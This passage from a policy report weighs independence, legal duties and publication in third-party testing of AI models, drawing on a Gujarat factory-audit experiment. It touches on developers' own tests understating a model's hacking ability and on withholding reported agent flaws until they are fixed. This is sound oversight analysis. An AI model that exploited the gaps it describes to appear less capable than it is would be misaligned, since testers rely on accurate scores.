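| Government tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models | Yes | No | Some, mostly by the developers | Developers worked to fix the reported flaws |
| Google's rerun of Meta's hacking tests | Yes | No | Yes | Researchers showed that Meta's method understated a model's ability |

The evidence is strongest for independence. In the Gujarat experiment, all the factories had the same legal duty and the auditors reported to the regulator, not the public, so neither a new duty nor publicity can explain the improvement. But the experiment combined independence with better pay and regular checks. Just calling a company's usual contractor an independent tester would probably achieve much less.

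The evidence for a legal duty is less direct. Gujarat's old audit system shows that a duty can produce bad information when companies choose and pay their auditors. A duty can also be hard to enforce. In the two years of the experiment, between a quarter and just over a third of the factories under the old system submitted no audit, though some were exempt or had closed.

The main argument for requiring outside testing of AI is that voluntary testing reaches only the companies that agree to it. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered, so we can't tell from their experience how a reluctant developer would behave. A legal requirement would reach developers that hold back, as Meta did with Muse Spark, but it might make developers cooperate less openly. The 2025 tests worked partly because developers shared internal documents and talked to the testers weekly or even daily, and a law could more easily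 compel a company to hand over a model than to cooperate that closely.

Requiring a test also doesn't give anyone the power to act on the result. A law that required only testing would still have let OpenAI release GPT-5.6. In Gujarat, pollution fell where the regulator was likely to impose severe penalties.

Publication is most useful for catching errors in the tests themselves, as it was with Meta's hacking scores and the LMArena episode. A developer can fix a flaw without publication, and publishing too early can do harm, as it would have if CAISI had alerted attackers to the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed them. A tester can publish its methods, scores and working time immediately, withhold a flaw until the developer has fixed it, and keep weapons tasks secret permanently.
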